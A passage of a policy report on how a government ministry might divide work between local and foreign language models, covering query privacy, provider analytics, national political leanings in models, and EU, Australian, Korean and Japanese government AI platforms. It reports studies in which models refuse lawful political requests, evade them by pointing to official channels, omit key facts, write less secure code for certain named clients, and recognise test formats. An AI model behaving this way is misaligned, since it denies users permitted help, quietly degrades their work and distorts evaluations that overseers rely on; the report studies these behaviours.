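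Another language model saw only the searches and tried to work out the private facts. It fully or partly succeeded in 34% of tasks when the agent was a small open-weight model. Telling agents to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training them only to solve the tasks made the leaks worse. When the researchers also penalised leaks during training, the rate fell to 6.5%, while the agent's accuracy rose from 49% to 58%. A ministry with the right engineers could train its local model this way before letting it write queries for a foreign one.

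If the ministry disguises its numbers, it should use the same disguise each time. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 60 test firms each asked 16 questions that included the same product's price and cost. An attacker recovered more as the questions accumulated if the firms changed the disguise each time, but only about as much as from a single question if they reused one disguise. But a consistent code also makes queries easy to link. If "site 7" always means the same hospital, anyone who identifies it once can reread everything the ministry has asked about it.

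### What a provider can learn from all its customers

AI companies already study their users' conversations in bulk. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system in which a language model identifies the topic of each conversation and other software groups similar conversations. Analysts can browse the groups, from broad ones such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. Anthropic's Economic Index uses the same approach to compare countries, and OpenAI has published a study in which software sorted ChatGPT messages by subject.

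Clio also has privacy protections. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, Clio's first model leaves out personal details, the software drops small groups of conversations (for example, those with fewer than 50), and a final model checks each summary for anything the earlier steps missed. These steps protect individuals better than institutions. If hundreds of officials asked about cholera in one week, their conversations could easily form a group large enough to keep, and its summary would be revealing even without names.

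This shows that a provider has the technical means to summarise a government's concerns. The provider could run the same grouping on a ministry's account and list what the ministry asked about each week. This does not show that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other provider has done so to a government. If a provider really deletes queries after replying, it can't analyse them later, though it would probably still have billing records. Whether a foreign state could demand stored queries is a legal question.

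### What the ministry can do, and at what cost

The easiest step is to turn off streaming, as Microsoft suggests to worried users. An eavesdropper then sees little more than the size of the answer and how long it took. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the kind of task could be identified 37% of the time from the volume of the answer alone, which is better than chance but far below the 67% for the full traffic pattern. Officials have to wait for the complete answer, which is annoying in a conversation but doesn't matter when translating a batch of leaflets overnight.

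A shared gateway sends every ministry's queries through one government account. If ten ministries each had the traffic in the example, and their daily variations were independent, the combined standard deviation would be about 632. The fall of 1,500 would be only 2.4 standard deviations, which could easily pass unnoticed. The gateway helps less in a national emergency, when several ministries change their habits at once, and it can't hide the health ministry if the text is obviously about hospitals. It also puts all the logs where one dishonest administrator could read them, and an outage would cut off every ministry.

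Dummy traffic adds invented queries to keep the daily total constant. The ministry has to set that total at the level of its busiest day. If the peak is 12,000 queries a day and the average is 9,130, it pays for an average of 2,870 dummy queries a day, which raises its query volume by 31%. The dummy queries must also be as believable as the decoys in a decoy system.

Even when the total is constant, routing can still reveal what people ask about. The study of routing records tested a rule that sent exactly one of every two requests from each person to the stronger model. The totals revealed nothing, but the router could still send the first request of each pair to either model. An observer who saw only those first choices could again tell the frequent medical askers apart 73% of the time. The ministry would therefore need to keep the timing and subjects of its traffic steady as well as the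 total, which is probably worth the money only for a few very sensitive offices.

If a ministry uses several providers, each one sees fewer of its queries. When queries are split at random among three providers, the chance that all three pieces of a puzzle like the Lee's Market one reach the same company is one in nine. The split does little to hide an outbreak, because each provider would still receive about 100 of 300 questions about cholera. The ministry also has to negotiate and check three contracts, and it can't easily divide an agent's work, since each step depends on the ones before.

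## Comparisons of how models from different countries answer

If an official asks a Chinese model and an American one for a briefing on press freedom in a neighbouring country, the two briefings may differ because of who trained the models. Disguises and padding limit what a foreign company can learn from the ministry's queries, but they don't change its model's answers.

### Telling a value conflict from a lack of skill

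Two models have a value conflict if they do the same official task differently because of a contested value, a legal tradition or a state's interest. If they differ because one translates badly, the difference is in skill. A tester can distinguish value conflicts from differences in skill by changing only the sensitive detail in a task and checking whether the answer changes.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, which shows it had the skill to help, but it did not give one for the same petition in Chinese cities.

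The researchers also asked Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they recognised 95% of the plain political criticism as opinion that didn't involve organising anyone. But the four models refused 42% of requests for help with such criticism.

A value conflict can lead a model to refuse a task, leave something out, frame the facts differently or recommend a different action. The ministry needs a different response to each, mainly because some are much harder to notice than others.

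### Refusals

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The American models refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering in general. However, most of the models date from 2023.

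Liu and colleagues tested newer models. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, so they were also more cautious about Chinese politics. A plain comparison of refusal rates would have shown much less. On a separate set of harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

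American models also treat other restrictive countries differently. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten widely used models for material critical of governments, such as protest flyers and poems. The requests covered five restrictive countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US), according to Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want*. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. The requests came from Australia, where no law forbids such criticism. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers, while Anthropic's Claude was among the models that refused more requests about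 the restrictive countries.

A refusal is the easiest form to handle because the official can see it. The router can then try another model, if the sensitivity gate allows that model for the query. This condition matters most in a cascade. If a local model refuses to summarise a complaint about injuries at a protest, the cascade may treat the refusal as a poor answer and send the complaint abroad.

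Refusal rates are also becoming a poor guide to a model's politics. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked current models hundreds of sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed Beijing's position instead.

### Omissions and evasions

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. In English, the figure was 2%. A ministry that tested such a model in English and counted only open refusals would miss most of these evasive answers.

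Some answers leave out the main fact or replace it. In Pan and Xu's test, a Chinese model described internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another called the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Two of the Chinese models had a rate of about 8%, so this problem did not affect all Chinese models equally.

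The evasion can spread to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan for *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced much of the answer with Chinese government positions about a third of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so about a quarter of the time. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon switched to saying that China is devoted to world peace.

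Displaced answers depended on the topic, whichever country the question was about. Questions about food, geography, education and most economic matters got normal answers unless they concerned Taiwan. On the ten worst topics, asking in Mandarin instead of English raised the share of displaced answers from 24% to 59%. GLM-5's share rose from 8% to 62%, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14%.

CEIAS thinks China's approval rules explain the pattern. A company must show that its model handles at least 90% of a 2,000-question test acceptably and wrongly refuses at most 5% of the harmless questions. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. A company that fears failing the test has good reason to make its model cautious about whole topics. The experiment can't prove this explanation. It is also limited because Claude scored the answers, each question ran only once per language,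 and the service that hosted the models may have added its own instructions.

Omissions are more dangerous than refusals because an official who doesn't know the subject can't see what is missing. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an omission found in Estonian tests of DeepSeek. When asked about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, the model vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that China had always supported peace.

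### Framing

Two models can include the same facts and still leave a reader with different impressions. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) measured this without asking the models for their opinions. Each model first answered a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read the answer and rated how its writer probably felt about Snowden, from very negative to very positive. The study covered 19 models, 3,991 political figures and the six official languages of the United Nations.

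American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and inclusion, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty. Baidu's model was closer to the Chinese government's positions than Alibaba's. A router that labels models only as "American" or "Chinese" would not account for these differences.

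*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used tasks closer to office work, such as outlining a report or writing a letter to a boss. Four models each received 36,000 writing requests, half in English and half in Chinese, on 60 political issues. The table shows how often a model's text was wholly favourable to its subject.

| Model | Issues about China, asked in English | Issues about China, asked in Chinese | Issues about the US, asked in English | Issues about the US, asked in Chinese |
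|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (American) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3 (American) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3 (Chinese) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

When asked in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini wrote one-sided praise on Chinese issues twice as often as DeepSeek did when asked in English. This is partly because all four models were more positive about everything in Chinese, including American issues, but the increase was larger for Chinese issues in every case. On average across all the issues, changing the language shifted the answers slightly more than changing the model's country of origin.

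Training data may explain some of this. Waight and Yang gave an open-weight model extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models' training data probably includes such material too. Several versions of Claude and GPT completed distinctive phrases from it 3% to nearly 10% of the time, according to Fortune (2026).

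The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. In an earlier CAISI test, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that test, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", though American models are also foreign to most governments.

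Framing can also enter work that isn't political. Ozerov found that in routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, add official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. The ministry could easily publish such a term in a leaflet listing where travellers need a vaccination.

### Changed recommendations

A model's leanings matter most when an official asks it what to do. The Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale tested models' leanings with the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, which repeats 400 short foreign-policy scenarios with different countries in the main roles. Models had to choose, for example, between escalating a dispute and calming it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time, and the small Llama 3.1 8B about 45%.

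CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that all eight models it tested recommended escalation more often when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising China or Russia. This is a value conflict by the definition above, because only the name of the country changed. But the models' own countries of origin explain little of the difference between them. The three that recommended escalation most often were the small Llama, Google's Gemini 1.5 and China's Qwen2, while a larger Llama was among the less escalatory. A government that trusts a large model may therefore get different advice from a smaller version of it. All eight models are now at least two generations old, so their exact rates are of little use.

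The customer's identity can also affect the security of the code a model writes. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Saying that the code was for use in Tibet, or adding similar details, made severe flaws up to 50% more likely. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Hirundo found a similar effect in Qwen3-Coder, whose code varied in security with the client named in the instructions. Hirundo publishes a modified version of that model, and nobody had replicated the result by the start of November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, though its report argues for building American alternatives. As a precaution, the ministry can leave its name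 and country out of coding requests.

### What a local copy keeps

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied when during training national leanings enter a model's weights, and therefore every downloaded copy. They compared seven open-weight chat models with their base versions, which had been trained on large amounts of text but not yet to follow instructions. Each model read about a dispute between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably.

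Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side during the further training. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from neutral about China in its base version to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1 in its chat version. The other three Chinese chat models were close to neutral or slightly against China. The French model Mistral favoured France only when asked in French, but this comparison is weak because in English it mostly didn't give one of the two permitted answers.

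Developers can train such leanings out, but not reliably. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the built-in guidance. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a chatbot for a Ugandan language, built on Qwen-3, still repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. If a health ministry used a similar model, it might soften patients' complaints about public hospitals.

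There is also evidence that a Chinese model's leaning towards China can be reduced. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in such camps. Ozerov also found that some retrained versions of Qwen were less favourable to China, although the original leaning sometimes returned. Running Chinese models as coding agents, without retraining, usually reduced the leaning too.

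The ministry therefore has to test the exact version it runs, with its own instructions and in its own languages. Results for the original model or for a hosted version may not apply.

### Adapted and home-built models

The ministry could tell a model where it is working instead of retraining it. Ozerov told models they were running inside a company in a particular country, and some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Asking for neutrality may change the answers less. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) had models judge national accounts of disputed historical events, and found that simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

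Companies also have their own policies on political answers, which regulators may influence. According to Fortune, Anthropic aims for Claude to be politically even-handed and reports a score of 94% on its own test. A ministry should check whether that test covers disputes in its own country before relying on the score. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement against companies that secretly train ideological distortions into their models (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Since the concern is secrecy, adapting a model might be acceptable if the company and the ministry both disclose it.

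A government can avoid depending on a foreign company's policies by training its own model, but that model may be worse at answering questions about the country. Scale argues that home-built models have mostly disappointed, with a few exceptions such as Singapore's SEA-LION. The company cites research suggesting that such models often trail frontier models even on local culture and language. Scale is a vendor, but its claim is plausible, because a frontier model may have been trained on more of the country's books and newspapers than a small national model.

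Sharing a country's values is different from knowing its culture. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, the German model Teuken, whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, gave clearly different answers from the other models when asked in French or Spanish. The Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the opposite end of the study's main scale. Home-built models can therefore have distinct political leanings, but the study didn't measure whether citizens share them. A ministry should test cultural knowledge and values separately. For example, it could check whether a model understands a regional word for fever, and then whether officials agree with how it describes a dispute over abortion.

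### From test questions to office work

These results may not apply to a health ministry's queries, because most of the tests ask about subjects that researchers chose for being contentious. The form of a question can also change the result. Ozerov got different, sometimes very different, answers when models had to reply only yes or no. Under that format, the models also more often identified the question as a test and reasoned about what the tester expected. Bladon and Bent excluded 48 of their 79 scenarios from the main analysis because the models' preferences didn't reverse consistently when the question changed from who acted more justifiably to who acted less justifiably.

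The studies also differ on how much language matters, but their findings can both be true because they measured different behaviours. Pan and Xu found that a model's origin affected refusals much more than the question's language did, while Lim and Röttger found that language had a slightly larger effect than origin on the stance of a text. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes an exception in which Qwen, asked about China's image abroad, followed official priorities more closely in English than in Chinese or Danish. The ministry should therefore test its models in every language its staff use.

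Several of the testers have something to gain, including the US government, companies that sell modified models, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament. Ko's *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English. University researchers without an obvious stake found leanings in the same direction, so the general pattern is fairly secure. The exact percentages are much less certain because they depend on the questions, the hosting service and the model's version.

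The largest gap in these studies is administrative work. None tested models on summarising a patient's complaint, sharing out medicines or applying one country's welfare law. Models from different countries may follow different legal traditions in such work, but this is untested. For example, a model trained mostly on American law might put the burden of proof on an applicant in a country where officials have a duty to investigate the claim.

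### Which tasks to restrict

In the rule for sending a query abroad, *b* (the cost of value conflicts) was one euro for every query. CEIAS's results suggest that a single average is misleading, so the ministry should set *b* by topic. DeepSeek slanted 81% of its answers to questions about a country's policy on Taiwan. If each slant that an official misses costs 100 euros, *b* for those questions would be as much as 81 euros, far more than the six euros that the foreign model's better answers were worth. For questions on education or geography, *b* would be close to zero.

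It also needs a different response to each form of conflict:

| Form | Can the official see it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | Try another model that the gate permits |
| Omission | Rarely | Get a second answer from a model with a different maker, and check both against a source |
| Framing | Sometimes | Compare two answers, and keep a list of official terms |
| Changed recommendation | Only by comparison | Let officials set the aims and priorities, and use the model for the calculation |

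Once a query has passed the sensitivity gate, the ministry can leave most technical and factual work unrestricted. This includes statistics on published data, ordinary programming and the translation of public leaflets. A simple program can check the leaflets for disputed place names.

For briefings on human rights, minorities, protests, territorial disputes or another government's foreign policy, officials should get answers from two models with different leanings. Models from different companies may still lean the same way. On the Taiwan question, DeepSeek gave slanted answers in 81% of cases and Qwen in 86%, so both gave slanted answers in at least 67%. Pairing either one with an American model would be better, though the American model may share some of their leanings when asked in Chinese. Asking in a second language is an easy extra check.

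If the ministry compared two models' answers for 300 of its 10,000 daily queries and each comparison took five minutes, it would need 25 hours of staff time a day. When the answers disagree, the official still has to find out which one is right. The ministry should therefore ask both models only about a short list of topics.

Complaints have to stay in the country, so the ministry could run two local models from different makers and compare their summaries of a sample of letters, looking especially for criticism that one of them leaves out. If it has only one local model, an official can read the sample instead.

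The supply plan and the benefit decision need the tightest limits on the model's authority. Either model can calculate the supply plan once officials have decided how much weight to give to age, distance or severity of illness. If the model chooses those weights, it is making a political decision, even if it runs on the ministry's own server. The same applies to benefit claims that require judgement. A model can list the relevant rules and evidence, but an official should reach a view before reading any recommendation from it.

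## How governments divide work between models today

On the government platforms in use in 2026, a person usually decides which model receives a query. Either an official picks a model from a menu, or the programmers of a government application pick one in advance. Written rules limit what data they may send to the model. The published accounts of these platforms don't describe any automatic router in operation, though two Australian public bodies have asked companies about one.

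### Choosing a model in GPT@EC

The European Commission manages GPT@EC, a chat service that it shares with other EU bodies. Of these platforms, it is most like the health ministry's arrangement, because staff use local and foreign models through the same interface. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, gives its staff access and describes where their text goes. Some models run on the Commission's own servers, some run in the clouds of the American companies Microsoft and Amazon, and the French company Mistral hosts its own. The model an official chooses determines which host receives the text.

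The Commission has switched off the cloud providers' abuse monitoring and instead runs a scanner on its own servers that checks every prompt and answer for abusive, offensive or harmful content. The providers process each query in memory without storing it, and their contracts restrict them from looking at it.

This scanner checks for abusive content, so it wouldn't stop a polite request to summarise a patient's file, even though the file is sensitive. But everything that passes between officials and the models already goes through it, so a ministry that copied the design could add a check for personal data at the same point.

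GPT@EC also has sensitivity levels for chats, and it never saves a chat marked "Sensitive non-classified" in the user's history. The EDPS doesn't explain which models each level permits. If that level also removes the cloud models, it works as a sensitivity gate based on a label. If it changes only the history, an official can mark a chat as sensitive and still send it to Microsoft's cloud. Another EU body could find out by opening a chat at that level and checking which models are available.

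A chat that is missing from the history may still be in the audit log. For every exchange, the log records the official's user ID, email and network address, the model, the full prompt and answer, and the scanner's result. The Commission encrypts the chats so that not even system administrators can read them, and keeps the log for a year. The EDPS mentions no exception for sensitive chats.

### The same tool under stricter rules

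The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, uses the same service with much tighter limits. According to the office's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), the pilot included only one model, GPT-4o in Microsoft's cloud, so the rules dealt with tasks and data rather than choosing a model.

Staff may use GPT-4o to edit drafts, look up basic information such as applicable laws, and summarise large documents. They may not use it to decide a case, make a recommendation, judge whether a complaint is admissible or rank complaints by priority. They also may not enter data about criminal convictions or special categories of personal data under EU law, which include health data. The EDPS is more permissive. Its staff can use GPT@EC in investigations and enter personal data if they follow data protection law, but they must review its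 output. They can't use it for decisions that have legal effects and are based solely on automated processing.

The Ombudsman's ban on ranking complaints is sensible but hard to follow. If a summary leaves out a serious allegation, the complaint may get less attention even though nobody asked the model to rank anything. The health ministry could reduce this risk by having an official skim the original letter before setting the complaint's priority.

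The word "in-house" can also be confusing. The Ombudsman's record restricts the pilot to "in-house LLMs", yet the only model it lists is the one in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft processes the data in Europe, but the record allows for transfers outside the EU when staff use Microsoft's models.

The two bodies also describe storage differently. The Ombudsman says users' chats are stored for at most 90 days and mentions a log of every access to the encryption keys. Someone may therefore be able to decrypt the chats, which would matter to an auditor.

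### Australia's rules about data

Australia relies more on labels. Its government marks ordinary business as OFFICIAL, more delicate material as OFFICIAL: Sensitive, and material that could do greater harm as PROTECTED, with further levels above that. *DTA releases guidance for govt use of public GenAI tools* (Pollock, 2025) reports that staff may not put anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above into public AI tools, and may never enter personal information.

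The Department of Finance has its own version of this rule. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes guidance from March and April 2026 under which the data's classification, not the task, determines which tool an official may use. The limits below come from that guidance, the department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, and its briefing for parliamentary hearings, *APS AI Plan* (2026).

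| Tool | Most sensitive data allowed |
|---|---|
| Public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | OFFICIAL, if not sensitive or personal |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | The same as public tools |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot inside the department's own network | PROTECTED |
| GovAI Chat, the government's own service, in its first trial | OFFICIAL |

Such a rule is easy to check, but officials have to remember which tool is which. "Copilot" and "Copilot Chat" sound alike, and an official who confuses them could put a PROTECTED document into a tool meant for ordinary business.

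Many queries also have no label, because labels are attached to documents. An official who types a question about closing a maternity ward has to classify it herself. She then acts as the sensitivity gate, and she will sometimes make mistakes, as software does. The published rules don't include an error rate for officials, so we can't tell whether they do better or worse than software.

A rule based only on classification also misses value conflicts. For example, a briefing on a territorial dispute may draw entirely on newspapers, so the rule would allow any of the tools. Australia's plan separately includes a committee that gives agencies non-binding expert advice on high-risk uses of AI.

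The Ombudsman's rules and the Australian classification rule would treat the health ministry's four jobs quite differently:

| Job | Under the Ombudsman's pilot rules | Under the Finance department's classification rule |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a published leaflet | No data rule against it, but not on the list of approved uses | Any tool |
| Summarising a complaint with a diagnosis | Not allowed, because of the health data | Only a tool cleared for the file's label, and never a public one |
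| Sharing out antivirals | The model may analyse the figures but not recommend a split | Depends on the label of the stock figures |
| Drafting a benefit decision | The model may edit the letter but not determine the outcome | Depends on the label, and never a public tool |

The Ombudsman's approach is better for the last two jobs, where the authority to decide is the main concern. The classification rule is simpler, and staff can apply it to jobs that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The health ministry could use both, with the classification label determining which models may receive the data and a short list of tasks limiting what the models may decide.

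### Two ways into GovAI

GovAI, the Australian government's shared AI service, has one interface for officials, called GovAI Chat, and another for software. *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) reports that GovAI Chat users choose a model according to how well it suits the task. The models come from several providers and run on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds in Australian data centres, with no data sent offshore. Because Microsoft and Amazon remain subject to American law, this arrangement protects the data's location better than Australia's control over the service.

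The first trial of GovAI Chat began on 28 April 2026 and could support up to 5,000 people. In May the Department of Finance expected to finish accrediting it for PROTECTED data in the third quarter of the year. By July, according to Gliddon and Pollock, the aim was to support such data from late 2026. Until then, an official with a PROTECTED document has to use another tool or do the work without AI.

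GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* describes a gateway that connects agencies' applications to models from several companies. The application sends a request that specifies which model to use. The gateway checks the application's key and permissions, passes the request to that model and returns the answer. The programmers who built the application therefore choose the model, and the official using the application may not know which model answered.

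The gateway doesn't check whether content is sensitive. Each agency has to provide its own filters, assess the risks and name a senior official accountable for the application. GovAI offers models hosted in Australia but also "global inference", which can process requests outside the country. GovAI Chat's ban on offshore transfers doesn't apply to the gateway, so an agency needs to check the location for each model it uses.

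Hosting models in the country can also delay access to the newest versions, which GovAI warns may arrive late because it relies on special agreements for Australian hosting. Its page lists GPT-4o, a model from 2024, though iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* shows that the government has since added others. When it compares models, the health ministry should use the accuracy of the version it can get. If the foreign model available to it is right 85% of the time instead of 90%, and the local one 75%, the gain from using the foreign model falls from 3 euros per query to 2.

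### American models on a Korean platform

South Korea's common platform lets central and local governments share AI models and computing power. Development started in May 2025, and a trial began that November. In October 2026, a member of parliament obtained a list of the models from the science ministry. 서 (2026), in *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*, names all eleven and counts four as domestic and seven as foreign.

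| Provider of the platform | Korean models | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS | Solar Open 2 (Upstage), Samsung LLM | Gemma 4 Vision (Google), GPT-OSS (OpenAI), Llama 3.3 (Meta) |
| Naver Cloud | K-EXAONE (LG), HCX-GOV-Think (Naver) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia), GPT-OSS (OpenAI), two models built on Google's Gemma |

Six of the ten models on a platform for civil servants are foreign, and all six come from American companies or build on an American model. Critics object that more than half the models are foreign, but their count is slightly too high because it includes GPT-OSS twice, once for each of the platform's two providers.

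People in the industry reply that domestic models would be preferable but can't realistically replace the foreign ones yet. They want the government to add domestic models gradually. They also defend having many models, because drafting, summarising, searching and translating may each need a different one.

The complaint about a model's nationality combines three different risks. The foreign models on the list are open-weight, so they count as local models if they run on machines the government controls. OpenAI then wouldn't see what a Korean official asks GPT-OSS, and it couldn't remotely switch off a copy that Korea had already downloaded. The risks of leakage and interruption are therefore much smaller than with a model on OpenAI's own servers.

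Value conflicts remain possible, because a model's leanings are built into its weights. The critics have a stronger case on this point and on future supply. If the American companies stopped publishing new weights, the Korean platform would keep its current models but fall behind.

A count of models is a poor measure of either problem, because it would be the same whether officials sent nine-tenths of their queries to Naver's model or to Meta's. The share of queries that each model answers would be more useful, preferably broken down by type of task. The type of task matters because the government should worry less about relying heavily on Gemma to translate leaflets than about relying on it even lightly to choose between welfare policies.

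### Japan's blind comparison

Japan is testing whether its own companies' models can replace others in official work. Its Digital Agency runs GENAI, a set of AI tools for civil servants. About 100,000 officials had access on 29 May 2026, according to AiSeek's *政府AI「源内」、約18万人を対象に大規模実証を開始* (2026), and the government plans to extend the trial to about 180,000 across all ministries. The trial runs until March 2027, and regular use is due to follow in the next fiscal year.

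The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, published in July 2026, describes how the agency compares three Japanese models with those already in GENAI. The three are tsuzumi 2 from NTT Data, Takane 32B from Fujitsu and PLaMo 2.0 Prime from Preferred Networks. They run on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service among the clouds approved for government. Officials in several ministries see answers from different models in random order, without the models' names, and choose the one they prefer. The agency planned several rounds of comparison between September and November.

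This is a better test for a government than the usual benchmarks, because the people who do the work judge the answers. Hiding the models' names also stops officials from favouring a model for being Japanese or famous. The agency wants government purchases to create steady demand for Japanese AI, and blind voting makes it harder for that aim to affect the scores.

The method still has weaknesses. Officials may prefer an answer that reads well over one that is correct, and they can't easily notice what both answers leave out. Each prompt also goes to two models, so officials can test only with queries that both models are allowed to receive. If one model were not allowed to receive patient files, the comparison would leave those files out. Laboratory tests of routers have the same limitation.

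The agency would need about 1,070 votes to measure the share of officials who prefer one model over another, with a margin of error of three percentage points at 95% confidence. Comparing each of the three Japanese models with a single rival on four types of task would take about 12,800 votes. That seems feasible with 100,000 users, but a ministry with 200 officials would have to accept less precise results.

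The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*, an overview with a list of announcements up to the end of October 2026, includes no results from the comparison. The agency intends to use the results to decide what to buy starting in the next fiscal year. Finding that Japanese models do as well on translation but worse on planning would be more useful than naming an overall winner, because it would let the government divide the work by task.

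The agency has published a user survey, which instead measures satisfaction and time saved. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) gives the main results. The survey received 6,439 replies in August and September. Of those who used GENAI at least once a week, 71.7% were satisfied, and the agency estimated an average saving of about 1.83 hours per person per week. Satisfaction among weekly users is likely to look high, because officials who found the tools useless have probably stopped using them.

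The time saving also measures the benefit of using AI compared with using none, while the health ministry needs to know how much more time one model saves than another. If a local model alone saved its officials 1.6 hours a week and a foreign one saved 1.83, the foreign model would save them only about 14 more minutes a week.

Japan is also adding foreign models. The Digital Agency announced a collaboration with OpenAI in October 2025. AiSeek's *Japan’s Digital Agency to Add OpenAI’s Frontier LLM Service to ‘Gennai’* (2026) reports that the agency decided to add a service based on OpenAI's most advanced model for its own staff, but gives no start date or number of users. That decision doesn't commit other ministries to using OpenAI.

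### What the platforms record

The table below compares the platforms. A dash means that the published accounts don't cover the point.

| Platform | Who picks the model | Where the models run | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT@EC, at the EDPS | The official | Commission servers, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral | User, model and the full chat, encrypted and kept for a year |
| GPT@EC, in the Ombudsman's pilot | The office, which allows only GPT-4o | Microsoft's cloud in Europe | Encrypted chats for 90 days, and every access to the keys |
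| GovAI Chat | The official | Australian data centres of Microsoft and Amazon | Standard government audit and access records |
| GovAI Model Brokerage | The application's programmers | Australia, with processing elsewhere available | Time, model and number of tokens, unless the agency asks for more |
| GENAI | – | Japan's government cloud, including SAKURA for the three Japanese models | – |
| Korean common platform | – | Systems provided by Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud | – |

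None of these logs is a full routing record. GPT@EC's comes closest because it records the query, the model that answered and the person who asked. Neither the EDPS nor GovAI lists the rule that permitted the choice of model or what happened to the answer afterwards. If an official copies a paragraph from the chat into a benefit decision and a colleague signs it, the log identifies only the official who asked.

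GovAI advertises "full logging of all API calls" for its Model Brokerage, but by default it records that a call took place but not what it contained. If an applicant appeals against a refused benefit, the log might show that a software application sent 1,800 tokens to Claude at 10:42 and received 600 back, which doesn't help her understand the refusal. The agency has to request fuller logging before the decision, because it can't recover the text later.

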